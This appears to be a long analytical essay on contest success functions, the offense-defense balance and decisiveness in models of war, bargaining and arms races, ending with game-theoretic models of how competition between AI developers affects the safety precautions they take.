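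Decisiveness enters Jervis's argument under the heading of the cost of being exploited, which is what a state suffers if it cooperates and its rival doesn't. One of his examples is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The two sides disagreed mostly about how much a lead matters. But under the same heading, Jervis also points out that losing sovereignty does less harm when the two states share a culture or an ideology, which is a point about G. A state can be relaxed about falling behind either because a small lag is unlikely to bring defeat or because defeat would be bearable, and the two reasons call for different evidence.

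Bressler and colleagues list several later definitions of the offence-defence balance: the ease of conquering territory (Van Evera), features of weapons that favour attackers or defenders (Liddell Hart), the resources that the offence needs to overcome the defence (Gilpin), and the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the defender's forces (Glaser and Kaufmann, and Lynn-Jones). Scholars also disagree about whether only technology can shift the balance or whether doctrine and geography can too. Bressler and colleagues include everything that helps an attacker against a defender, except the quantity of arms. On that view, each pair of states has its own balance. For example, the English Channel made attack harder between Britain and France than between France and Germany.

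The definition by cost ratio doesn't isolate λ, because the ratio also depends on m. If "taking territory" means having an even chance of taking it, and both sides pay the same for a unit of force, λ determines whether the ratio is above or below 1, but m affects its size. With λ = 3, the attacker needs 33% of the defender's force at m = 1 and 58% at m = 2. A general planning an invasion will want better than an even chance. For a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, with λ = 1, the attacker needs 9^(1/m) times the defender's force, which is nine times as much at m = 1, three times at m = 2, and only 1.25 times at m = 10. By this measure, a rise in m looks like a shift towards the offence. But the force a defender needs for a 90% chance of holding out falls by just as much, so the rise favours whichever side has the larger force, whether it is attacking or defending.

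#### Fearon's sensitivity

Other work uses "offense dominance" to mean m itself. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, writes that some scholars use the term when small changes in resources imply a large change in the military odds. He adopts this usage and notes in a footnote that Hirshleifer calls the same thing "decisiveness". In Fearon's model, two states bargain over territory, and a state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held beforehand. Who starts the war makes no difference, so offense dominance in this sense involves no advantage to the attacker. If the chances took the ratio form, with territory in place of arms, a state holding 55% of the land would win 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10, whether it attacked or was attacked.

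The meaning later changed in Fearon's own work. Bressler and colleagues say they use their balance parameter as Fearon did in a 2018 article, where it multiplies the attacker's arms and is therefore λ.

#### Hirshleifer's trenches

Hirshleifer treated these quantities separately in his 1989 article. He let the two sides value the prize differently, and he noted that each side's effort could also have an effectiveness coefficient, which he left out for simplicity. Such a coefficient is similar to λ, but it describes a particular army rather than the role of attacker or defender. For example, the German units in Dupuy's data fought better man for man, and they would have kept that edge when defending.

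Hirshleifer later linked low decisiveness to defenders having the advantage, and in 2000 he counted medieval Europe, part of the American Civil War and the First World War among the periods when defence dominated. The First World War is a good test of whether low m explains this dominance. In 1915 the French and British launched repeated offensives on the western front with more troops than the Germans opposite them, and gained very little ground. Bressler and colleagues mention that in the Second Battle of Champagne the French had three times as many men and guns in the sector as the Germans and still could not break through.

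A low m can't account for that by itself. If λ were 1, a side with three times the force would win 75% of the time at m = 1, 63% at m = 0.5, and 50% at m = 0, but never less than half the time. If attackers with a three-to-one superiority won only a quarter of their battles, λ would have to be 1/9 at m = 1 and 1/3 even at m = 0. Trenches and machine guns lowered λ, whether or not they also changed m.

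Hirshleifer's reading works better if p is a share of the contested ground instead of the chance of taking all of it. At m = 0.25, a side with three times the force ends up with 57% of the ground, so even a large superiority hardly moves the front, as in 1915. His reading also works better if the attacker is always the stronger side. A low m helps the weaker side, so it favours the defence only when the defender is weaker. An attacker with half of its rival's force wins 3% of the time at m = 5 and 41% of the time at m = 0.5.

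The German victories early in the Second World War are harder to classify. Bressler and colleagues attribute the shift towards the offence partly to doctrine, since Germany grouped its tanks in independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry and encircle enemy armies, while France dispersed more of its tanks among the infantry. λ rose if this allowed an attacker to beat a defender of equal strength, whereas m rose if it meant that a modest local superiority now led to the collapse of an entire army. The fall of France in 1940 fits both explanations, and we can't tell them apart from a single campaign.

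#### One letter, two meanings

The notation adds to the confusion, because Bressler and colleagues write their offense-defense parameter as m, the letter Hirshleifer used for decisiveness. When the prize gap is 1, setting either parameter to 1 gives an effort of 0.25. Raising m to 2 lowers effort to 0.22 in Bressler and colleagues' model but raises it to 0.50 in Hirshleifer's, so a reader who applied one paper's result to the other would get the direction of the effect wrong. Bressler and colleagues' formula fixes decisiveness at 1, and their general assumption that arms have diminishing returns would rule out a higher value in the ratio form.

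λ might not be a constant either. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define the balance through contest success functions and ask what happens to it as both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software vulnerabilities, growth in investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. The three-parameter formula can't produce this, because doubling both forces leaves its odds unchanged. It would need something like a separate exponent for each side. If the attacker's odds were 4a/b^1.5, for example, two equal forces of 4 units would give the attacker odds of 2 to 1, forces of 16 would give even odds, and forces of 64 would give odds of 1 to 2. Here neither side has pulled ahead, so the change has nothing to do with a lead.

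### The case for a single parameter

There is a reasonable argument for ignoring these distinctions. Attackers choose when and where to fight, so they usually have more force at the point of attack, and a high m turns that local lead into a victory. First strikes also usually do some damage, and m magnifies its effect. If every real attack comes with a small edge of this sort, m and the attacker's advantage will rise and fall together, and a historian with data on a few dozen wars has little hope of estimating them separately. A government worried about being attacked cares about its chance of losing, whichever of these factors is responsible.

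When rivals meet more than once, m can also affect G. Suppose the winner of a first contest enters a second one with 10% more arms than the loser, and the second prize is worth 100. At m = 1, the first winner has a 52% chance of winning the second contest and the loser has 48%, so winning the first contest rather than losing it is worth about 5. At m = 10, the chances are 72% and 28%, and the difference is worth about 44. Higher decisiveness in the second contest therefore raises the prize gap in the first. In a long rivalry where each win strengthens the winner, a high m and a large G would tend to occur together.

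This is a good reason to expect the quantities to be correlated, but a single number combining them would still be a poor guide to policy. Take two rivals with m = 10, each able to destroy 10% of the other's forces in a surprise attack. If both disperse and protect their forces so that a first strike destroys nothing, the first-strike advantage drops from 0.48 to zero while m stays the same. If protection only halves the damage, the advantage is still 0.25. Conversely, an agreement that lowered the stakes would reduce the arms that both sides buy without changing the odds of a surprise attack. In the model of an expected war, a rise in m from the baseline increases spending while a rise in λ reduces it, so an index that merged them could not predict whether spending would rise or fall.

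### When the rules decide how much a lead counts

A contest may also look decisive because of how the outcomes of many smaller struggles add up. Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, study two contestants who compete on several identical battlefields at the same time, such as parties fighting over electoral districts or firms competing across research projects. Each battle follows the ratio form, with an exponent r that they restrict to 1 or less. They call r discriminatory power, which is what this literature otherwise calls decisiveness. A separate prize schedule sets the share of the total prize a contestant gets for winning a given number of battles. For example, winning four battles out of seven earns four sevenths of the prize under a proportional schedule and the whole prize under majority rule.

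The schedule's range, which is the difference between the share for winning every battle and the share for winning none, plays the role of G. If a contestant gets a quarter of the prize for losing every battle and three quarters for winning them all, the range is a half. Kuang and Lu show that changing the range while keeping the shape of the schedule scales every effort in proportion. Halving the range halves both sides' effort but doesn't change the ratio of their efforts or the probability that either stays out. This is a sharper version of the single-contest result that the size of the stakes changes how much effort the rivals make but not who is likely to win.

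The shape of the schedule is another matter. With r = 1 and equal costs, two contestants under a proportional schedule each spend 0.25 of the prize, however many battles there are. Under majority rule they spend more as the number of battles grows, because the whole prize can depend on a single close battle:

| Battles | Each spends under majority rule | Chance of the prize with 50% more effort |
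|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.55 (not an equilibrium) | 0.71 |

Under the proportional schedule, a contestant with 50% more effort expects 60% of the prize in every row.

Luck plays the same part in each battle throughout the table, but the contest as a whole becomes more decisive as the number of battles grows. With three battles, each side spends what it would in a single contest with m = 1.5. The equivalent is m = 1.9 with five battles and 2.2 with seven, which is above the limit of 2 for a contest between equals. Kuang and Lu find that the equilibrium in definite efforts breaks down at seven battles. Each side would be spending 35/64 of the prize for an even chance of winning it, so it would do better to withdraw, and instead both randomise. With six battles, each side spends 15/32 of the prize, slightly less than half, and the equilibrium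 still holds.

So a high m for a whole rivalry doesn't prove that its individual battles are predictable. Each battle could be close to a coin toss if whoever wins most of them takes everything. An observer would need to see the results of single battles, not just the final winner, to tell the two cases apart, because those results depend on r and not on the schedule.

Kuang and Lu's model has no counterpart to λ, because its battles treat both contestants alike except in their cost of effort. Adding λ would give the attacker an edge in every battle, which majority rule would magnify. At equal efforts, an attacker with λ = 1.5 would win each battle 60% of the time and a majority of seven battles 71% of the time. It would have the same chances without that advantage if it put in 50% more effort than its rival.

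## When do the models predict fighting instead of armed peace?

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both know roughly how a war would go, they could agree on a division that reflects their chances and avoid the damage. According to Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the central puzzle about war is that wars are costly but still happen. Explaining a war therefore requires showing why the two sides didn't settle, not only that one side would probably have won.

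If a prize is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and state 1 would win with probability p, then fighting is worth p − 0.1 to state 1 and 1 − p − 0.1 to state 2. Any division that gives state 1 between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1 is therefore better than war for both. These divisions form the bargaining range, whose width is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2, regardless of m.

A high m moves the range without changing its width. If state 1 has 10% more arms, it wins with probability 0.52 at m = 1, so the range runs from 0.42 to 0.62. At m = 20 the probability is 0.87 and the range runs from 0.77 to 0.97. State 1 can demand far more in the second case, but state 2 also has far more reason to accept. Fearon credits this point to Wittman. State 2 may have to concede a lot, but it would still prefer that to fighting.

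Garfinkel and Skaperdas add two reasons to settle. One is risk aversion, and the other is that war can distribute the spoils badly. If the people of a conquered province flee, the winner gets land with no one to work it, while the loser has workers but no land for them.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach a settlement. Each may know more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and have an incentive to exaggerate them. Or they may find terms that suit both but be unable to trust each other to keep them.

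A high m makes the first problem worse because it magnifies the effect of errors about strength. Suppose two equal states each believe they are 5% stronger than the other. At m = 1, each expects to win 51% of the time and will accept a 0.41 share of the prize. At m = 10, each expects to win 62% of the time and demands at least 0.52, so their demands add up to more than the whole prize. The second problem, trust, takes several forms, and m affects all of them.

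### When striking first pays

The range above assumes that a state's chance of winning is the same whoever starts the war. Suppose instead that a surprise attack destroys 10% of the rival's forces, as in the earlier first-strike example. If two states are equal, the one that strikes first wins with probability 0.53 at m = 1. After subtracting the cost of war, striking first is worth 0.43 of the prize, so both states prefer an even split. At m = 10, the striker wins with probability 0.74, and striking first is worth 0.64. Each state would then need at least 0.64 of the prize to hold back. Together they would need 1.28, which is more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both.

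The range disappears when the first-strike advantage exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.2 here. The advantage is 0.05 at m = 1 and 0.48 at m = 10. With these costs and this much damage, it passes 0.2 at an m of about 3.8.

This result needs a high m, a damaging first strike and fairly small losses from war. If a surprise attack does no damage, the range stays open at any m. The same is true if each side's losses from war equal half the prize, since even certain victory would then be worth no more than an even split.

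If the attacker is the one that loses 10% of its forces at the start, a high m makes peace easier. Attacking is then worth 0.37 at m = 1 but only 0.16 at m = 10, where two equal states could both accept any division from 50–50 to 84–16.

### Bargaining over land that wins wars

A deal may also fail to last because the states are dividing something that makes them stronger. In Fearon's 1996 model, a state's odds in war depend on the land it holds, and the states bargain over land in repeated rounds. In each round, state 1 proposes a division, often by simply seizing some land, and state 2 either accepts it or starts a war that eliminates one of them. If state 2 accepts, state 1 enters the next round stronger.

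State 1 will then take the most land that state 2 would give up rather than fight. Thomas Schelling called this salami tactics. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, which is the ratio form at m = 1, the slice is c(1 − δ)² per round, where c is state 2's cost of war and δ is the weight it puts on each round relative to the one before. If δ is 0.9 and a war costs as much as all the land yields in one round, a tenth of the land's total value, the slice is 1% of the land per round. If land had no effect on military strength, state 1 could take 10% at once, but it would then stop. States resist harder when a concession will weaken them later, so they give up less at a time but keep making concessions.

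What happens over many rounds depends on how sensitive the odds are to land. Fearon solved the model exactly for chances that rise with territory in a straight line, and near an even split the slope of that line corresponds to m. With the same δ and cost of war, his formulas give:

| Slope | State 1 starts with 50% | State 1 starts with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Approaches 70% | Approaches 70% |
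| 1 | Has everything after 50 rounds | Has everything after 70 rounds |
| 2 | Has everything after 26 rounds | Drops to 10% within 9 rounds |

At a slope of 0.5, both starting points lead to the same stable division of land. This division favours state 1 only because state 1 makes the offers, and it moves towards an even split as the states become more patient. A state that gives up land at this slope loses strength more slowly than it loses land, so it soon prefers fighting to giving up more.

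At a slope of 2, each concession weakens the loser so much that it has to make a bigger one next time. The starting shares determine which state loses all or nearly all of its share. When state 1 starts with 30%, it falls to 10% even though it makes the offers, and it keeps that 10% only because state 2 would lose more by fighting for it.

Fearon calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the present division forever. Suppose that one state has 80% of the land, the other has 20%, and war costs each a tenth of the total value. In the ratio form with decisiveness m = 0.5, the small state wins a third of the time, so fighting is worth 0.23 to it, more than the 0.20 it holds. At m = 2, the large state is dissatisfied instead, because it wins 94% of the time and fighting is worth 0.84 to it. At m = 1, neither state is dissatisfied.

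Fearon proved that if both states can choose war in every round, and land moves steadily in one direction, peaceful bargaining must favour the dissatisfied side, whatever the rules of negotiation. When m is low, this bargaining leads to a rough balance from most starting points, but when m is high and the states start out unequal, it eliminates or nearly eliminates the weaker one.

So in this model a high m leads to conquest without war. The weaker state gives in every time because each slice is too small to fight over. War breaks out only if the slices are large or one of them matters a great deal. Fearon's example is a river between two capitals. Suppose that each state holds its own bank and half the land, state 1 would win a war 70% of the time, and an army that has crossed the river is certain to win. With the same costs, fighting is worth 0.6 to state 1 and 0.2 to state 2, so state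 1 would rather fight than keep its half. Both would be better off if state 1 took 65% of the land and stopped. But state 2 knows that once state 1 is across the river it could take the rest, so state 2 fights.

The same thing can happen if land comes only in indivisible pieces and the states care enough about the future. Fearon finds that, whether m is high or low, the states then stay at peace when the balance between them is even or extremely uneven, but go to war when it is moderately uneven. The larger state presses the demands that start the war if m is high, and the smaller state does if m is low.

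### When deterrence costs too much

In the territorial model, the states don't choose how much to arm. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) lets them choose both how much to arm and whether to attack in each round. Arms deter attack, help to take territory, and give a state more say in other disputes. The states would like to limit their military spending, but each has to keep enough arms that the other doesn't want to attack. Fearon calls this requirement the war constraint.

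Arming to deter a rival also makes war more attractive, because a state that spends heavily on arms every year gets less out of peace and could end the rivalry by winning. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too. This can happen even if neither state misreads the other's intentions, which is the main difference from the usual account of the security dilemma.

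Bressler and colleagues' version of this model allows a worked example. Two states each have an income of 1 per round and split disputed issues worth 0.2. Each round counts half as much as the one before. The winner of a war gets all the disputed issues immediately and the loser's income from the next round on. It never needs arms again, but it bears a war cost of 0.2 in every round. The loser gets nothing more.

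With these numbers, winning is worth 2. If each state spends b on arms in every round, peace is worth 2(1.1 − b). A state that secretly prepares an attack spends a instead of b, and gets 1 − a plus 2 times its chance of winning. Deterrence works if no choice of a beats peace. The smallest b that achieves this depends on the attacker's multiplier, λ, and on decisiveness:

| λ | Arms needed at m = 1 | Arms needed at m = 2 |
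|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | No amount is enough |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The last column goes beyond Bressler and colleagues' own case of m = 1. It shows that a higher m can end an armed peace even when the defender has a large advantage (λ well below 1). At λ = 0.25 and m = 2, an attacker building up by surprise would spend 0.73 against the defender's 0.21 and win about three quarters of the time.

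The result therefore depends on how much a state can add to its forces before its rival notices. In Fearon (2011), *Arming and Arms Races*, weapons accumulate and a state can add only one unit per round, which the other side then sees. In the simplest version an attacker wins for certain if it has r times the defender's arms and loses otherwise. (Fearon writes m for this ratio, so in that paper a higher m means a less decisive contest.) Two equal states build until one more unit wouldn't give either of them enough for a successful attack, and then they stop. They stop at the first whole number of units above 1/(r − 1):

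| Force ratio needed to win | Units each side builds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | No limit |

In this model, a small required lead produces a long arms race but no war. War becomes possible when Fearon lets the chance of winning vary continuously with the two arsenals. The states then fight in the first round if they foresee a build-up so expensive that they would be better off with an even chance in a war now. This is more likely if attackers have the advantage or if the states care a lot about taking each other's territory.

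### Fighting now to avoid arming later

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that, when a victory lasts, caring about the future can make a government less willing to keep the peace. In repeated games, caring about the future usually has the opposite effect, because players cooperate today to avoid losing cooperation tomorrow.

Their model has two periods. In each, two equal states arm and then either divide a resource or fight over it. They can agree on how to divide it, but they can't make a binding promise about future arms. A war destroys part of the resource in both periods and eliminates the loser. In the last period the states always settle. Because they know they will split the savings from avoiding war, they arm less than they would for a war. If war would destroy a fifth of the resource, they spend a fifth less on arms. But they still arm, and a state that won a war in the first period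 wouldn't have to.

If w is the weight on the second period and φ is the fraction of the resource that survives a war, both states prefer to fight in the first period when

φ > (1 + w) / (1 + w + wm/2)

Put in terms of destruction, they fight if a war would destroy less than the following share of the resource:

| Weight on the future | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 14% |
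| 1 | 11% | 20% |

War becomes more attractive when states look further ahead, because they count more periods of the winner's gains. Greater decisiveness (a higher m) also makes war more attractive, because it leads states to spend more on arms in every period of peace, and victory ends that spending. War can therefore occur in these models even when neither side has misjudged anything or has an advantage from striking first.

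The figures are also rather low. Over two periods, a war that destroyed a quarter of the resource would never be worth fighting if m is no higher than 1, the range Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider. A longer future would make more destructive wars worth fighting. But if the defeated state could recover and rearm, the winner would have to keep arming too, and the motive for war would weaken. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that a similar argument can work even if the loser survives, but the loser must end up much weaker than the winner.

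### Can an advantage for attackers leave states better off?

Bressler and colleagues argue that as λ rises from very low to very high, states first become worse off and then better off. Most writers on the offense-defense balance believe instead that an advantage for attackers is bad for everyone.

They begin with a single round in which the arms are given and each state decides whether to attack. Two things matter: whether λ is above or below 1, and whether attacking a peaceful rival is better than staying at peace. Together these give four scenarios:

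| | Peace beats attacking | Attacking beats peace |
|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | Stable deterrence: neither attacks | Rope-a-dope: one attacks and the other defends |
| λ above 1 | Security dilemma: either peace or attacks by both | Offensive war: both attack |

War is impossible in equilibrium only under stable deterrence. In the security dilemma, both states would rather have peace, but a state that expects an attack will attack too, because it doesn't want to be the defender. Under offensive war, a state will attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Bressler and colleagues give the example of August 1914, when Germany and France invaded each other within days, both wrongly believing that attackers had the advantage.

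The remaining case, rope-a-dope, is named after Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting George Foreman wear himself out before hitting back. Each state would most like the other to attack it, but if the other stays passive, it would rather attack than accept an unattractive peace. The German commander Falkenhayn reasoned similarly at Verdun in 1916. He planned to threaten the city so that the French would counterattack into his artillery, and he expected to lose two men for every five French. The actual losses were about equal.

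A rise in λ can only make war more likely in this first version. The U appears once states choose their arms. With m = 1 and the same incomes and costs as in the deterrence example, the model gives:

| λ | Outcome | Each spends on arms | Each nets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Peace | 0.03 every round | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | Peace | 0.08 every round | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | Peace | 0.24 every round | 1.72 |
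| 1 | War | 0.50 once | 1.50 |
| 3 | War | 0.38 once | 1.63 |
| 9 | War | 0.18 once | 1.82 |

While peace lasts, a rise in λ hurts both states because deterrence takes more arms. Once there is war, spending peaks at λ = 1, as in the earlier model of an expected war. A large jump in λ can leave both states better off than they were at peace. At λ = 0.75, each state nets 1.72 from a peace that requires heavy arming, and at λ = 9, each nets 1.82 on average from a war that permanently ends the burden of arms. But both states do best when the defender has a strong advantage.

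The saving on arms disappears if states care about the future almost as much as the present, because they then put everything they have into the war at any λ. Bressler and colleagues therefore add a second mechanism. They treat a war as a series of operations, each of which costs k and either ends the war or leads to a stalemate and another operation. If the chance of a stalemate is 1/(1 + λ), the expected cost of the war is k(1 + λ)/λ, which is 10k at λ = 1/9, 2k at λ = 1 and about 1.1k at λ = 9. (Their working paper prints the fraction upside down, but the steps before it and the discussion after it both imply this form.) They call a war "decisive" if one operation is likely to end it. This sense is unrelated to m, which determines how likely a small lead is to win.

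This prediction depends entirely on the assumption that stalemates become rarer as λ rises. The assumption is plausible, and several earlier writers share it, but it isn't a result of the model.

### If the war is costly or doesn't end the rivalry

The U-shaped result requires that a certain victory would be better than peace. Under what Bressler and colleagues call the "Pyrrhic victory condition", losses from war are so large that even a certain victory would be worse than peace, so nobody attacks at any λ. In the example, this happens when war reduces the winner's payoff by more than 0.6 per round. They suggest that nuclear weapons may put many countries in this position today.

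But the case for a quick war fails well before that point. If the cost is 0.4 instead of 0.2, peace lasts until λ = 1.5, where the arms burden is heaviest and each state still nets 1.90. Welfare still falls and then rises again, but it never returns to the level of the worst armed peace, because war yields at most 1.80 on average, however large λ becomes.

The average also combines two very different outcomes. In the war at λ = 9, the winner gets 2.82 and the loser 0.82. If the states were risk-averse, valuing outcomes by their square root, and still spent the same on arms, the war would be worth the same to them as a certain 1.67, which is less than the 1.72 they would get at peace under λ = 0.75. The average may also matter little to a government that would not survive losing the war.

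The other requirement is that the war is final. In the model the winner never arms again, so one expensive war can beat many rounds of moderately expensive peace. If the winner instead had to spend 0.2 per round on garrisons in the conquered country, the effect would be the same as raising the cost of the war from 0.2 to 0.4, which eliminates the gain from fighting.

Bressler and colleagues' own cases raise doubts on this point. One is Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until Toyotomi Hideyoshi and two others built permanent armies and used siege cannon to take castles that had been hard to conquer. The unified country later had a long peace. But Hideyoshi, who had united Japan by 1590, was left with a huge idle army and followers to whom he had promised new lands, which helped lead to his invasion of Korea in 1592. That war lasted six years and killed at least hundreds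 of thousands of people.

Their other main case is China, which the state of Qin united in nine years, from 230 to 221 BC, after new siege engines had made fortifications vulnerable. The speed fits the model, but the Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later and civil war followed, so the victory wasn't final. The model also predicts smaller forces when attackers have a large advantage, but by the end of the period the two largest states had armies that Bressler and colleagues put in the millions.

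Napoleon's campaigns better support the prediction about arms. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and Prussia in 1806 with 160,000, striking quickly with the troops he had. Before invading Russia in 1812, where distance and poor supplies favoured the defender, he spent months assembling 685,000 men for what became his costliest campaign. But he controlled far more of Europe by then and could raise more men, so λ may not be the main reason for the difference.

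Governments can also be wrong about λ. Bressler and colleagues list wars whose planners expected a quick victory but got years of attrition, including Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia in 1914, Germany's on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's on Iran in 1980. In their model, believing that attackers have the advantage is enough to start a war, but the war is short only if that belief is true. They accept that their results call for caution, and that a voluntary union of states would save the same money on arms without a war.

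If war would do so much damage that no side could gain from winning, a rise in λ from new weapons, including AI-enabled ones, would not make attacking worthwhile. This depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. An effective missile defence, or a strike that could destroy the other side's nuclear forces, would make victory worth having again, and then both λ and m would matter.

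## Does a more decisive race make AI developers less careful?

In the models of war, rivals spend money on arms and suffer destruction. Technology races can do another kind of harm, because a developer in a hurry may skip the work that keeps its own product from causing a disaster. Most models of such races assume that safety work lowers performance. A higher m then usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small gain in performance has a larger effect on who wins. The size of this added danger depends on how far apart the rivals are and what they know about each other.

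### A race that the best performer always wins

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score always wins, as in the all-pay limit. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

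A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. At η = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at η = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 0.1, even the least capable reckless team beats a careful one, but if μ is 10, recklessness seldom makes up for a lack of capability.

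How careful the teams are depends on what they know. Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both then choose the same s and each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs, so the cut brings in εηs/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, so it costs ε/2. Gain and cost are equal at

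s = μ/(2η)

With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, each team chooses 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 0.20.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, it chooses a level of care s = x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team takes less care because it seldom wins, and so seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, and because it has more to gain from a better score. With the same η, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses s = 0.26, and one at the top of the range chooses 0.76.

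If both capabilities are public, only the leader's margin Δ matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/η, again up to 1, because at any higher safety level the laggard would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Only their own | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Everyone's | 0.49 | 0.73 |

*(μ = 1.44, η = 0.9)*

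The teams are most careful when they know least about capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard because spreading true information does harm. They also find that risk falls as μ rises and that it increases with enmity between teams. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce the risk when capabilities are private and matter a lot, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team.

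### Replacing certainty with odds

In this model, a team that is ahead by a millionth of a point always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let luck play a part. Their contestants are two states building a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. State 1's performance is k1 = x1 − s1, and it wins with probability

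p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k1 − k2)))

This is the logistic difference form. The ratio form wouldn't work here, because a weak state that takes full precautions has a negative performance. State 1's expected payoff is

p1·s1 + (1 − η)·p2·s2

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar logistic contest to study a moratorium.

When two equal states know each other's capability, with m = 5 and η = 0.9, it is an equilibrium for both to choose a safety level of 0.44, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.244. If one state cut its safety to 0.34, it would win 62% of the time, but its technology would fail more often and its expected payoff would fall to 0.231. If it raised its safety to 0.54, it would win only 38% of the time and its expected payoff would fall to 0.233.

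In general, a little more safety helps state 1 only if it wins, so the gain is p1 per unit. The cost is the fall in its chance of winning, m·p1·p2, times the difference between winning and losing, s1 − (1 − η)s2. State 1 does best where

s1 − (1 − η)·s2 = 1/(m·p2)

For equal rivals this gives s = 2/(mη). They take full precautions as long as m is no higher than 2/η, which is about 2.2 at η = 0.9, and above that their safety falls in inverse proportion to m. Solving the same conditions for a leader that is 0.3 ahead gives:

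| m | Equal rivals' safety | Equal rivals' risk | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk with this lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
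| Infinite | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The last row shows the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of one third and the laggard chooses one thirtieth. The leader's safety level is 0.3 higher, which uses up its whole lead, so their performances are almost identical. The laggard could win by cutting its safety slightly further, but it would then own a technology that works about one time in thirty. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − η, or a tenth, of the value of a technology that works one time in three, which is worth the same. So it has no reason to overtake. The leader can't be any more careful, because the laggard would then overtake it.

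When neither state has a lead, both take no precautions and disaster is certain. Neither can do better by changing its choice alone, because a state that took precautions would lose to a rival that took none.

Between equal rivals, risk rises all the way to this limit. When one rival has a lead of 0.3, risk peaks at some m above 20 and then falls slightly. While luck still matters, the leader needs extra performance in case it is unlucky. As m grows very large, a tiny advantage in performance is enough to win, so the leader can trade that extra performance for more safety.

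In the difference form, the size of m always depends on the unit of effort, which here is the performance a state gains by dropping all its precautions. At m = 6, a state that did so against an equal but fully careful rival would have odds of about 400 to 1 of winning. If it cut its safety by only a tenth of the full range, it would win 65% of the time, so even modest corner-cutting gives a state a substantial advantage at this level of m.

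### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues study the same three conditions as the earlier model. When states know no capabilities, or only their own, they find that risk rises with m unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher when m is extremely high than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, risk climbs steeply at first and declines slightly above m = 20, which fits the pattern in the table for a lead of 0.3.

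States that know nothing about capabilities are again the most careful. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, they take full precautions until m reaches about 4.8, and the risk then rises towards 0.20.

The paper's best-known result compares private and public information about capabilities. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to race, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the first effect is stronger when m is low and the second when m is high. In their figure, again for μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer than private information below about m = 6 and riskier above it.

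An earlier version, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives the numbers on either side of the switch. At m = 4 the winner's expected safety is 0.69 with public capabilities and 0.64 with private ones. At m = 7 it is 0.53 and 0.55. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside these numbers, but they fit 0.9.)

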